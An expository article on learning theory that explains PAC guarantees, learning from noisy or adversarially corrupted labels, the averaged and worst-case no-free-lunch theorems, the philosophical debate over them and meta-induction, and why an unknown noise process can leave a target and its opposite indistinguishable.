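# No-free-lunch theorems and learning from data corrupted in an unknown way

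## Learning from examples, corrupted data, and what a guarantee promises

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how computer programs generalise from examples. Its no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method is better than another over all possible problems, so anyone who guarantees good results must assume something about which problems can occur. If an unknown process has corrupted the examples, for instance by attaching wrong labels to some of them, a guarantee also requires an assumption about which corruptions can occur. Much of the theory concerns how weak this second assumption can be.

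### Learning a rule from labelled pictures

Suppose a company wants a program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Nobody can write the rule down, so the company collects a few thousand photographs, pays people to type "cat" or "dog" under each one, and gives them all to a learning program. Each photograph is an *input*, $x$, and the word under it is its *label*, $y$. The *target*, $c$, is the true rule, which assigns every photograph the animal actually in it. The learner uses a *sample* of $m$ labelled photographs to produce a rule, $h$, called a *hypothesis*. The company then runs $h$ on unlabelled photographs.

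The usual assumption is that photographs arrive independently from a fixed probability distribution $D$, which the learner does not know. The *error* of a hypothesis, which many authors call its risk, is the probability that it mislabels a fresh photograph from the same source:

$$\mathrm{err}(h)=\Pr_{x\sim D}[\,h(x)\neq c(x)\,].$$

The company cannot compute this number because it knows neither $D$ nor $c$. But it can count the mistakes each rule makes on the training sample, and the most common method in learning theory, *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), chooses the rule that makes the fewest.

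That recipe fails badly if the learner may choose any rule at all. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give a small example in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008). The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, labelled −1 if they are below one half and +1 otherwise. One possible rule repeats the given label for any number in the training sample and assigns +1 to every other number. It makes no mistakes on the sample, so ERM may well select it, but it is wrong on half of all fresh inputs, which is as bad as tossing a coin.

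So the learner picks its rule from a restricted set, called a *hypothesis class* $H$. For the photographs, one might reduce each picture to 20 yes-or-no features (pointed ears, visible tongue, collar and so on) and allow only rules of the form "it is a cat if it has pointed ears and no collar". A rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are $3^{20}$ rules, about 3.5 billion. This is a tiny fraction of the $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways of sorting the 1,048,576 possible feature combinations into cats and dogs.

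Even the best possible rule may make some errors. In a tiny, blurred picture, a cat and a small dog can look identical, so the same input sometimes shows one animal and sometimes the other. If nine in ten such pictures show cats, the best answer is "cat", and it is wrong one time in ten. The rule that gives the most probable label for every input is the *Bayes classifier*, and no rule has a lower error. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, every rule is wrong for at least 40% of people of that height. Where each input has one correct label, the Bayes classifier for correctly labelled data is the target.

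### The PAC guarantee

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a standard for what it means to learn a class of rules. His standard now goes by the name *probably approximately correct* learning, or PAC learning. In words: whatever the target is, provided that it belongs to a known class, and wherever the inputs come from, the learner will very probably output a rule that is nearly right. As a formula, with $h_S$ for the rule that the learner outputs after seeing the sample $S$:

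$$\text{for every } c\in C \text{ and every } D:\quad \Pr_{S}\big[\,\mathrm{err}(h_S)<\varepsilon\,\big]\;\geq\;1-\delta .$$

Here $C$ is the class of possible targets. The user picks the accuracy $\varepsilon$ and the confidence parameter $\delta$, both small numbers. The number of examples the learner needs may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and $C$, but not on the true target or distribution.

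Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why each part of the formula is there. The $\delta$ allows for an unlucky sample, since a few hundred photographs could by chance all show the same two breeds. The $\varepsilon$ allows for errors on rare cases, since a learner that has never seen a hairless cat cannot be expected to classify one, and it might have to see every possible input to avoid all such errors. Because the guarantee holds "for every $D$", the user does not have to describe the environment, but training and use must share the same $D$. Servedio compares this to an animal that has learned on the savannah which plants are good to eat, and whose knowledge may be useless in a rain forest.

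The remaining phrase, "for every $c\in C$", is where the user's knowledge of the problem enters. The class $C$ specifies what sort of regularity the learner may rely on. Some regularity is necessary because, as Servedio points out, there would be nothing to learn if every label were a fresh coin toss.

For a finite class the guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose the target belongs to $H$ and all the labels are correct. Then at least one rule in $H$, the target itself, fits the whole sample, and the learner outputs some rule that fits it. Call a rule bad if its error is $\varepsilon$ or more. A given bad rule agrees with one random example with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and with all $m$ of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\leq e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon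 m}$. This is no more than $\delta$ once

$$m\;\geq\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For the 3.5 billion cat rules, the formula gives 532 photographs for an error below 5% with 99% confidence. Going from 20 features to 40 squares the number of rules but raises the requirement only to 971, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of rules. For the set of all rules on 20 features, the formula gives about 14.5 million examples, nearly fourteen times the number of distinct inputs. The guarantee is useless at that point because anyone with that much data could almost look up the answers.

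Many useful classes contain infinitely many rules. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how rich such a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows with the dimension.

All this concerns how much data a learner needs. Valiant cared equally about computing time, and Servedio stresses that finding a rule that fits the sample can be very hard computationally even when a small sample is enough. Corruption raises both kinds of difficulty, but the ones that matter most below are limits on the information in the data, which no amount of computing can remove.

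### Clean data and observed data

The proof above assumed correct labels, but paid human labelers make mistakes. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured how often in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They had three paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site label each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small images in ten classes. Judged against the collection's original labels, a single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote among the three was wrong 9.03% of the time. They also built a deliberately bad set, using a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, and 40.21% of its labels were wrong.

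Agreement among annotators doesn't prove that a label is correct either. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the pictures, but only 59.79% had three correct labels. So on about 240 pictures, three people independently gave the same wrong answer, unless the original label was mistaken.

We can describe such a situation with two distributions. The *clean distribution* $P$ generates pictures with their correct labels, and the *observed distribution* $\tilde P$ generates the pictures and labels that the learner receives. A *noise process* turns clean examples into observed ones. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (Van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) gives a medical example in which the learner has only the records of an expert's apprentice, not the expert's own, but still aims to diagnose as well as the expert.

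When the noise touches only the labels, and its effect depends only on the true class, a small table of flip probabilities describes it completely. Suppose the annotators of the cat and dog pictures behave like this:

| | Annotator writes "cat" | Annotator writes "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shows a cat | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Picture shows a dog | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Write $T(\tilde y\mid y)$ for the entry in row $y$ and column $\tilde y$. The observed distribution is then

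$$\tilde P(x,\tilde y)=\sum_{y}P(x,y)\,T(\tilde y\mid y).$$

If half the pictures show cats, 60% of them will be labeled "cat" ($0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3$), and a quarter of those will show dogs. Overall, one label in five is wrong, so even the target, which classifies every picture correctly, has a 20% error rate when measured against the training labels.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) calls a rule's error on clean data its *risk*, and how often it conflicts with the observed labels its *disagreement rate*. ERM can only push down the disagreement rate, while the company cares about the risk. With the table above, this does no great harm, since "dog" is still the most common label for a dog and the target still has the lowest disagreement rate of all rules. But if the annotators become more careless and label 60% of the dogs "cat", the target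 disagrees with 35% of the labels, while the rule that answers "cat" to every picture disagrees with only 25%. Given enough data and a class that contains both rules, ERM will then rank the useless rule above the target, and more photographs from the same annotators will only make this more certain.

A learner that knows the table can correct for the corruption even in this case. Suppose 75% of the labels are "cat". If $p$ is the true share of cats, then $0.9p+0.6(1-p)=0.75$, so $p=0.5$. Van Rooyen and Williamson prove a general version, in which the learner reweights its losses so that their average over corrupted data equals the average of the original losses over clean data. The learner must be given the table, and the table's effect must be reversible. With two classes, the second condition fails only when the two rows are identical, in which case the labels carry no information about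 the animal.

Much of the standard theory doesn't need to distinguish between the two distributions, so the difference is easy to overlook. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf observe that the label for a given input can vary either because the picture is ambiguous or because an annotator made a mistake, and that the cause makes no difference to learning. This is true as long as rules are judged on fresh labels from the same source. In their example, the correct label is always +1 and one label in ten is flipped at random. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training example errs about 18% of the time on fresh noisy labels, compared with 10% for the best possible rule. On correct labels, the copying rule errs 10% of the time and the best rule never errs, so the 10% error that seemed irreducible came entirely from the annotators' mistakes.

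Noise can also do more than flip labels. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025), a paper on removing the influence of bad training data from a finished model, uses a formula in which the process may alter the picture as well as the label. If $\eta$ is the share of examples that the process has corrupted, the observed distribution is the mixture

$$p_{\text{mix}}=(1-\eta)\,p_{\text{clean}}+\eta\,p_{\text{corr}} .$$

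This still treats the examples one at a time, but Diochnos allows for an adversary whose treatment of each example depends on everything that came before it. The examples are then no longer independent, so we have to describe the distribution of the whole sample.

### One more "for every"

A guarantee for corrupted data has the same form as the PAC guarantee, with one addition. Let $\mathcal N$ be the set of noise processes under which the guarantee is supposed to hold, the *admissible corruptions*. Then

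$$\text{for every } c\in C,\ \text{every } D \text{ and every } N\in\mathcal N:\quad \Pr_{\tilde S}\big[\,\mathrm{err}(h_{\tilde S})<\varepsilon\,\big]\;\geq\;1-\delta ,$$

where $\tilde S$ is a sample that has passed through $N$. The sample is corrupted, and $\mathrm{err}$ still means error on clean data. Diochnos gives a definition of this kind for three types of label noise. In it the learner receives an upper limit on the noise rate, somewhere below one half, and may use more examples as that limit approaches one half. With two classes and a flip rate of exactly one half in both directions, the label is a coin toss.

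If $\mathcal N$ contains only the process that changes nothing, the formula is the ordinary PAC guarantee. If it contains a single known table, the correction of van Rooyen and Williamson applies, provided the table can be undone. If it contains every process, it includes the one that swaps all the labels, and under that process a learner that fits the observed data perfectly is wrong about every animal. The useful sets lie between these extremes, and each relies on an assumption about the world that may be false. For example, a table assumes that all pictures of dogs are equally likely to be mislabelled, but Wei and colleagues found that their annotators' mistakes depended on the particular picture as well as its class. On that evidence, even a guarantee that covers every two-by-two table with small enough off-diagonal entries would not cover those annotators' mistakes.

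A *noise-agnostic learner* is a method that receives no description of the noise process. This differs from *agnostic learning*, which makes no assumptions about how labels arise and guarantees only performance close to that of the best rule in a fixed class, measured on the observed distribution.

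## The no-free-lunch theorems for learning

The PAC guarantee covers only targets in a class $C$ that the user has fixed in advance. Two theorems rule out a learner that does well on every target and so needs no prior knowledge of the problem from its user. The *averaged* no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learner has the same average error on inputs outside its training data when all targets get equal weight. The *worst-case* theorem shows that for each learner there is some target, even with perfectly clean labels, on which it does badly although another learner would do well.

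### Three pictures and eight targets

Suppose only three pictures exist, and each shows a cat (C) or a dog (D). There are $2^3=8$ possible targets. The learner sees the correct labels of pictures 1 and 2 and has to guess the label of picture 3.

Suppose the hypothesis class contains only two rules, "always cat" and "always dog". ERM chooses the rule that makes fewer mistakes on pictures 1 and 2, and anti-ERM chooses the rule that makes more. If the rules tie, both methods answer "cat".

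| Target (pictures 1, 2, 3) | ERM on picture 3 | Anti-ERM on picture 3 |
|---|---|---|
| C C C | C, right | D, wrong |
| C C D | C, wrong | D, right |
| C D C | C, right | C, right |
| C D D | C, wrong | C, wrong |
| D C C | C, right | C, right |
| D C D | C, wrong | C, wrong |
| D D C | D, wrong | C, right |
| D D D | D, right | C, wrong |

Each method is right about picture 3 for four targets and wrong for the other four. As many targets on the list break the pattern of the first two pictures as continue it, and anti-ERM seems absurd because we expect the third picture to resemble the first two. The methods tie only on this unseen picture. Over all three pictures, ERM's average error is 1/3 and anti-ERM's is 2/3, because ERM does better on the two pictures whose labels it was given.

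Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give an example in which all methods of guessing have the same distribution of mistakes, not only the same average. Someone guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories and $2^7=128$ possible methods of guessing. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

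### The averaged theorem

*A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) presents a version of the general result and cites earlier work by the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert. Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) gives the fullest early treatment.

Let the set of inputs $X$ be finite, with two possible labels, and let $U$ be the set of inputs that the sample leaves out. Assume that $U$ is not empty. Write $h_c$ for the rule that the learner outputs when the target is $c$, and $\mathrm{err}_U(h_c)$ for the share of inputs in $U$ that this rule mislabels, which Wolpert calls the *off-training-set error*. Then for every learner

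$$\frac{1}{2^{|X|}}\sum_{c}\mathrm{err}_U(h_c)=\frac12 ,$$

where the sum runs over all $2^{|X|}$ targets.

For any input $x$ in $U$, the proof pairs each target $c$ with the target $c'$ that gives $x$ the other label and agrees with $c$ everywhere else. The sample does not contain $x$, so the learner receives identical data from $c$ and $c'$ and outputs the same rule for both. That rule is right about $x$ under one of the two targets and wrong under the other, so its average error at $x$ is one half. This holds for every $x$ in $U$ and therefore for the average over $U$. A randomized learner has the same average error, because it answers "cat" with the same probability under both targets.

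Schaffer concluded that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by an equal amount of bad performance in others. Wolpert compared *cross-validation* with anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation is a standard way of choosing among several learning algorithms, in which each is trained on part of the data and the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the rest is kept. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that makes the most mistakes. Wolpert found that, loosely speaking, anti-cross-validation has the lower expected error on unseen inputs for as many targets as cross-validation does.

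The result depends on counting every mistake as equally bad. Suppose a forecaster may answer with any number between 0 (dog) and 1 (cat), and the loss is the square of the distance from the truth. Always answering one half gives a loss of 1/4, while answering only 0 or 1 gives an average loss of 1/2 over all targets. In a Santa Fe Institute working paper, Wolpert accordingly accepted that under squared loss some algorithms are better than others before any assumption about the target. But this advantage comes from hedging, which requires no data.

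### What happens when labels are wrong

The proof of the averaged theorem does not require the labels to be correct. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, states the theorem for any *likelihood*, meaning any rule that gives the probability of each training set once the target is fixed. His one condition is that, given which inputs are in the sample, the observed labels may depend on the target only through its values at those inputs.

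Random flips satisfy this condition, and so does an adversary who looks up the true labels of the sampled pictures and changes whichever ones he likes. Under any such process, the targets $c$ and $c'$ are still equally likely to produce any given training set. We measure the learner's error against the target, not the corrupted labels, so its average error on unseen inputs is again one half. The condition would fail if the labels carried information about pictures outside the sample. For example, if an annotator labels picture 2 with the animal that is actually in picture 3, a learner that copies this label to picture 3 will be right for all eight targets.

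Averaged over all targets, noise makes labels at unseen inputs neither harder nor easier to predict. It makes prediction harder at the sampled inputs, where the learner no longer knows the correct label, but off-training-set error excludes those inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a similar point against Wolpert's preference for this measure, arguing that if labels vary by chance, the learner still has something to estimate at inputs it has already seen. Wolpert now describes off-training-set error as an analytical tool, neither the right nor the wrong way to measure performance.

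One might hope that the learner could at least work out how noisy its data are. Magdon-Ismail (2000), in *No Free Lunch for Noise Prediction*, proved that with additive noise and equal weight on all targets it cannot: no finite data set changes a Bayesian's beliefs about the noise. The reason is easiest to see with two labels. Suppose the noise flips each label with probability $\eta$ and no picture occurs twice in the sample. If each picture is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, independently of the others, then the observed label is "cat" with probability

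$$\tfrac12(1-\eta)+\tfrac12\,\eta=\tfrac12$$

for every value of $\eta$. A spotless data set and a worthless one then have exactly the same distribution. To learn anything about the noise from such data, one must already have some expectation about the target.

### The worst-case theorem

The textbook version comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*. It uses the ordinary error, which counts mistakes on all inputs, including any that were in the sample. Fix a learner and a sample size $m$, and suppose that there are at least $2m$ possible inputs. Then there are a target $c$ and a distribution $D$ for which

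$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{err}(h_S)\big]\;\geq\;\frac14 ,$$

even though every label is correct. A different learner, one that always outputs $c$, has error zero on the same problem.

The proof reuses the pairing of targets. It takes $D$ to be uniform over $2m$ inputs and treats each of their $2^{2m}$ labellings as a possible target. A sample of $m$ examples contains at most $m$ different inputs, so at least $m$ are unseen. Averaged over the targets, the learner is wrong half the time on each unseen input. The unseen inputs have at least half the probability under $D$, so the learner's expected error, averaged over the targets, is at least $\frac12\times\frac12=\frac14$. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so at least one target gives an expected error of 1/4 or more.

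This argument also gives all targets equal weight, but only to show that a bad target exists. The conclusion holds even if some targets are more likely than others.

The bound on the expected error also rules out a PAC guarantee. Let $p$ be the probability that the learner's error is at least 1/8. Its expected error is at most $p+\frac18(1-p)$, so an expected error of at least 1/4 requires $p \ge 1/7$. Therefore, no learner given $m$ examples can achieve an error below 1/8 with probability greater than 6/7 on every target.

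The bound gets worse for the learner as the sample covers less of the domain. The photographs with 20 yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 possible inputs. A sample of 10,000 leaves more than 99% of them unseen, so for every learner there is a target on which its expected error exceeds 49.5%. In lecture slides, Ben David (2024) gives the limiting form, in which every learner does as badly as a coin toss on some perfectly predictable labelling rule. Hirata (2025) has since given a formal, machine-checkable proof of the textbook theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

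On a finite domain, the no-free-lunch problem disappears once the learner has seen a correct label for every input. When an unknown noise process corrupts the data, however, even unlimited data may not be enough to learn the target. In practice the domain is usually far too large to cover, so the solution is to restrict the set of possible target functions.

The proof required all $2^{2m}$ labellings of some set of $2m$ inputs to be possible targets. If the target belongs to a class of VC dimension $d$, this is impossible for any set of more than $d$ inputs, so the proof no longer applies once $2m$ exceeds $d$. The 3.5 billion cat rules, for instance, cannot label 32 inputs in every possible way, because that would take $2^{32}$ rules, about 4.3 billion. The proof therefore does not apply to a sample of 16 photographs, though it takes several hundred to guarantee an accurate rule.

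If the VC dimension is infinite, then for every $m$ the class contains all labellings of some $2m$ inputs, so no sample size is enough. This proves the "only if" half of the statement that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

### Are all targets equally likely?

The worst-case theorem shows that every learner fails on some target. The averaged theorem seems to show more, that no learner is better than any other, and critics immediately objected that it gives all targets equal weight. This amounts to labelling every picture by tossing a fair coin, so however many photographs of cats the learner has seen, the next label is still fifty-fifty. Rao and colleagues, in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995), agreed that Schaffer's law was true but held that it was relevant only in "a uniformly random universe". Nobody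 could learn anything in such a universe.

Wolpert replies that the theorem is a way of comparing algorithms and doesn't assume that real targets are equally likely. A critic who says only that they are *not* equally likely has given no reason to prefer any particular algorithm. To give one, the critic must say which targets are more likely. Wolpert also proves a version that averages over all probability distributions on the targets. If one algorithm does better than another under some of these distributions, it does correspondingly worse under the rest.

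Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, objects that this merely moves the equal weights up a level. Suppose an event has probability $p$, and we give equal weight to every value of $p$ between 0 and 1. The probability we should then assign to the event is

$$\int_0^1 p\,dp=\frac12 ,$$

which is the coin toss again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald likewise think that the change of level settles nothing, and they question whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to learning problems at all. Wolpert had placed the burden of proof on the user of an algorithm, who must show that the true distribution of problems favours it. In their view, the person who claims that all algorithms are equivalent has to justify the weighting that makes them so.

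The critics have the stronger argument here. The averaged theorem is correct as a count of targets, but choosing an algorithm also requires deciding how much each target should matter, and weighting them equally is a substantial assumption. Wolpert is still right that rejecting equal weights doesn't establish what to use instead. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim that needs no weights. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. The worst-case theorem is an instance of this claim. Every such algorithm therefore has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some generalisations over others that the same data would allow.

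### Do real problems favour simple rules?

A weighting that favours simple targets may be better. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The rule "It is a cat if it has pointed ears and no collar" determines the labels of all 1,048,576 feature combinations, so a very short program can print the whole list of labels. But there are fewer than $2^{N-10}$ programs shorter than $N-10$ bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the $2^N$ possible lists of $N$ labels can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Weighting all targets equally therefore puts nearly all the weight on lists without any usable pattern.

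Goldblum and colleagues, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), argue that the learning problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit it well. If so, one family of methods may work across a wide range of real problems, even though it must fail on most logically possible targets. Lattimore and Hutter, in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), had already replaced the uniform average with a bias towards structured problems. They intended this bias to favour no class of structured problems over another, and defended it by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations.

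This provides the particular weighting that Wolpert demands, and the success of the same few methods on many kinds of data is some evidence for it. But it is an assumption about the world, which the no-free-lunch theorems neither contradict nor support. It is also hard to apply directly, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

A preference for simple targets does not help decide whether annotators have swapped all the "cat" and "dog" labels. If a rule is simple, so is its exact opposite, because a program can produce the opposite by running the original program and swapping the two labels.

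### Algorithms that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply to Wolpert is that the theorems concern *data-only* algorithms, which are fixed mappings from data to a rule. This reply does not depend on what the world is like. ERM becomes such a mapping only once somebody supplies a hypothesis class; without one, its output is undefined. They therefore call ERM *model-dependent*: it takes both the data and a class (the "model") as inputs, and the user states his assumptions about the problem by choosing the class. Bayesian learning works similarly, with a prior distribution as the additional input. We can reasonably ask whether ERM makes good use of the class it receives, but we cannot reasonably demand that it succeed with every class.

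For a finite class $H$ it does. Whatever distribution the examples come from, provided they are independent,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{err}(h_{\mathrm{ERM}})\big]\;\leq\;\min_{h\in H}\mathrm{err}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|}{2m}} .$$

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a fixed rule's error rate on the sample is far from its true error. Covering all the rules at once multiplies this bound by $|H|$, which becomes $\ln|H|$ after taking logarithms. With the 3.5 billion cat rules and 10,000 photographs, the square root is about 0.033, so on average ERM comes within 3.3 percentage points of the best rule in the class, and anti-ERM comes within 3.3 points of the worst by the same calculation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it perverse to say that the two methods are equally justified.

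A similar bound holds for cross-validation in its simplest form, which trains $k$ algorithms on the first half of the data and keeps the one that does best on the second half. Its expected error exceeds that of the best of the $k$ by at most $\sqrt{\ln k/m}$, or about two percentage points for 100 algorithms and 10,000 examples. Anti-cross-validation has an error close to that of the worst of the $k$.

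The averaged theorem seems to contradict the bound. Under the theorem, ERM and anti-ERM have the same average error, but under the bound, ERM is near the best rule and anti-ERM is near the worst. Wolpert concluded in 1996 that a low error on a large training set and a small VC dimension do not together make a low error on unseen inputs likely.

Wolpert leaves out the inputs in the sample when measuring error, while learning theory usually includes them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this difference cannot fully explain the conflict. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million examples, the two expected errors differ by less than about one in a million.

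The explanation is that under equal weights the best and worst rules in the class are almost equally bad. In the cat example, if a coin toss decides the label of each of the 1,048,576 inputs, and all inputs are equally common, the probability that even one of the 3.5 billion rules labels more than 50.5% of them correctly is below one in a trillion. ERM finds a rule close to the best in its class, but the best rule is barely better than guessing. When the sample is large enough for the bounds to be tight, anti-ERM can beat ERM only if the class is useless in this way.

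So the justification for ERM is conditional. Anyone with reason to believe that the class contains a good rule also has reason to trust ERM to find one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this leaves the choice of class unjustified, and that deep learning fits their account poorly. A large neural network can represent almost any rule, so its hypothesis class hardly restricts anything. The useful bias seems to come from the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data. The user of such a network therefore relies on an assumption that isn't written down anywhere, which makes it hard to check.

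The conditional justification also requires that the training examples come from the distribution on which we judge the rule. Corrupted labels violate this requirement, so learning can fail even when the class contains the target, as with the annotators who labelled 60% of the dogs "cat".

### Hume's problem and meta-induction

In the eighteenth century the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies our expectation that the future will resemble the past. Logic alone can't justify it, because a break in the pattern involves no contradiction. Experience can't either, because arguing that nature will stay regular since it has been regular so far already assumes that the future will resemble the past. The no-free-lunch theorems are a mathematical form of the point about logic. Wolpert argues in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that a priori reasoning alone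 cannot link a learning machine's good fit on the training set to a low error elsewhere, so anyone who relies on such a link is assuming something about the physical universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, reply that inductions need not all rest on one grand assumption. Each needs some assumption of its own, such as that a given set of 20 features is enough to tell cats from dogs, and people can and do argue about assumptions this specific. They concede that each assumption would need support from further inductions, so Hume's problem remains, though it is no worse for machines than for anyone else.

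Gerhard Schurz thinks more is possible. His 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved* defends *meta-induction*, a strategy for someone who can observe other forecasters. Every day several forecasters predict an event, and the meta-inductivist, who sees their predictions and all past results, bases her own prediction on how well each has done so far. In the simplest version she copies the current leader, which can go badly wrong. Suppose forecaster A is right only on even days and forecaster B only on odd days, and she copies A whenever they are tied. On day 1 she copies A and is wrong. B now leads, so on day 2 she copies B and is wrong again. The two are then tied and the pattern repeats, so she is wrong every day, although each forecaster is right half the time. Schurz therefore favours a version that combines the forecasters' predictions, with weights that depend on their past success. In the long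 run it does as well as the best forecaster, whatever the sequence of events.

Wolpert accepts that such guarantees exist and calls them free lunches, but he denies that they solve Hume's problem. Averaged over all possible sequences, the meta-inductivist's next prediction is still wrong half the time. Her advantage is in direct comparisons on the same sequence. This is consistent with the averaged theorem, because one method can beat another slightly on most targets and lose heavily on a few. Wolpert argues that, under the usual principles of Bayesian decision theory, such an advantage is no reason to prefer a method.

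He also proves that in some situations cross-validation does worse than a coin toss while anti-cross-validation does better. For example, both might choose between predicting the more common label in the sample and the less common one. If all the sampled pictures show cats and all the others show dogs, cross-validation gets every remaining picture wrong and anti-cross-validation gets them all right. Wolpert takes this to refute the claim that meta-induction will succeed whenever any method does.

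Schurz replies that in the example, anti-cross-validation's predictions are hidden from its rival. His theorem concerns only forecasters whom the meta-inductivist can observe, and if she could observe this one, her success rate would approach its own. Averaging with equal weights gives zero probability to the set of all infinite sequences in which meta-induction outperforms inferior methods. There are uncountably many such sequences, and Schurz argues that they are the only ones in which an intelligent method has any chance, so it makes no sense to exclude them from the start. He concedes that the meta-inductivist may do slightly worse than the best forecaster in the short run, but he considers this acceptable for a method that does well when events are regular and avoids heavy losses when they are not.

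Schurz's reply is sound for the guarantee he offers, but that guarantee is relative to the available forecasters, just as ERM's is relative to a hypothesis class. If none of the forecasters is any good, following the best of them achieves little. The meta-inductivist also needs a true record of past events, because she has no other way to rank the forecasters. If somebody falsifies the record, she will come to trust whoever best predicts the false entries.

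## Why an unknown noise process leaves two answers open

The meta-inductivist with the falsified record cannot recover, because the record is her only evidence. A learner with corrupted labels is in the same position, since its output depends only on a sample from the observed distribution. If two different truths, each with its own noise process, lead to the same observed distribution, the learner cannot distinguish them and is wrong about at least one.

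### A target and its opposite

Suppose that animals with pointed ears are cats, animals with floppy ears are dogs, and annotators write the wrong word under a random 30% of the pictures. Now suppose instead that animals with pointed ears are dogs, animals with floppy ears are cats, and annotators write the wrong word under a random 70% of the pictures.

| Truth and noise | Pointed ears: labelled "cat" | Floppy ears: labelled "cat" |
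|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears mean cat, 30% of labels wrong | 70% | 30% |
| Pointed ears mean dog, 70% of labels wrong | 70% | 30% |

The rows are identical. In general, flipping a target's labels at rate $\eta$ produces the same observed distribution as flipping the opposite target's labels at rate $1-\eta$.

Anyone who looks at the photographs will see which row is true, but only by using knowledge of animals that the learner does not have. If the pictures were scans of a newly discovered disease, perhaps nobody would know enough to tell.

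Cross-validation doesn't help, because it scores each rule on held-out labels that have passed through the same noise. The rule "pointed ears mean cat" disagrees with 30% of those labels in both cases, and its opposite disagrees with 70%, so cross-validation picks the first rule in either case.

### What "identifiable" means

A guarantee for corrupted data covers a set of admissible pairs, each consisting of a clean distribution and a noise process. A feature of the truth is *identifiable* if it is the same in any two admissible pairs that produce the same observed distribution. Identifiability doesn't depend on sample size, because the definition assumes the observed distribution is known exactly, as if from infinitely many examples.

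A learner may be able to identify the best rule, called the Bayes classifier, without being able to identify the noise. Suppose annotators write "cat" under 80% of one kind of blurred picture. Perhaps 80% of these pictures show cats and all the labels are correct, or perhaps 90% show cats and the annotators flip one label in eight, since $0.9\times0.875+0.1\times0.125=0.8$. The best answer is "cat" in both cases, although the noise rates differ. *Robust Loss Functions for Machine Learning in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (Toner, 2025) treats recovering the Bayes classifier as a weaker demand than recovering the noise process. Recovering the classifier is enough for a company that only wants its pictures sorted.

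Because the definition concerns pairs, one can also make the target identifiable by restricting the targets without changing the assumptions about the noise. For example, the opposite of the cat rule "it is a cat if it has pointed ears and no collar" is "it is a cat if it lacks pointed ears or wears a collar", and none of the 3.5 billion rules from earlier has that form. So if the company knows that the target is one of those rules and uses at least two features, and every feature combination occurs, the target is identifiable under random flips at any single rate other than one half. A one-feature rule is still ambiguous because its opposite is also one of those rules.

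Knowing how common cats are can also rule out the opposite target. If 60% of all pictures show cats, the opposite target would label only 40% as cats.

### Half the disagreement

When two targets remain possible, a simple bound gives the price. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be targets with two classes, and suppose that each, together with some admissible label noise, produces the same observed distribution. The noise changes only labels, so the inputs have the same distribution $D$ in both cases. Let

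$$\Delta=\Pr_{x\sim D}[\,c_1(x)\neq c_2(x)\,]$$

be the probability that the targets disagree. Then every rule $h$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_1(h)+\mathrm{err}_2(h)\;\geq\;\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \max\{\mathrm{err}_1(h),\mathrm{err}_2(h)\}\;\geq\;\frac{\Delta}{2},$$

where $\mathrm{err}_i$ is the error measured against $c_i$.

To prove the bound, we add the error rates of $h$ under the two targets. There are only two labels, so on any input where the targets disagree, $h$ is wrong under exactly one of them, and the input adds its probability to the sum. An input where the targets agree adds either nothing or twice its probability. The sum is therefore at least $\Delta$, so the larger error rate is at least $\Delta/2$.

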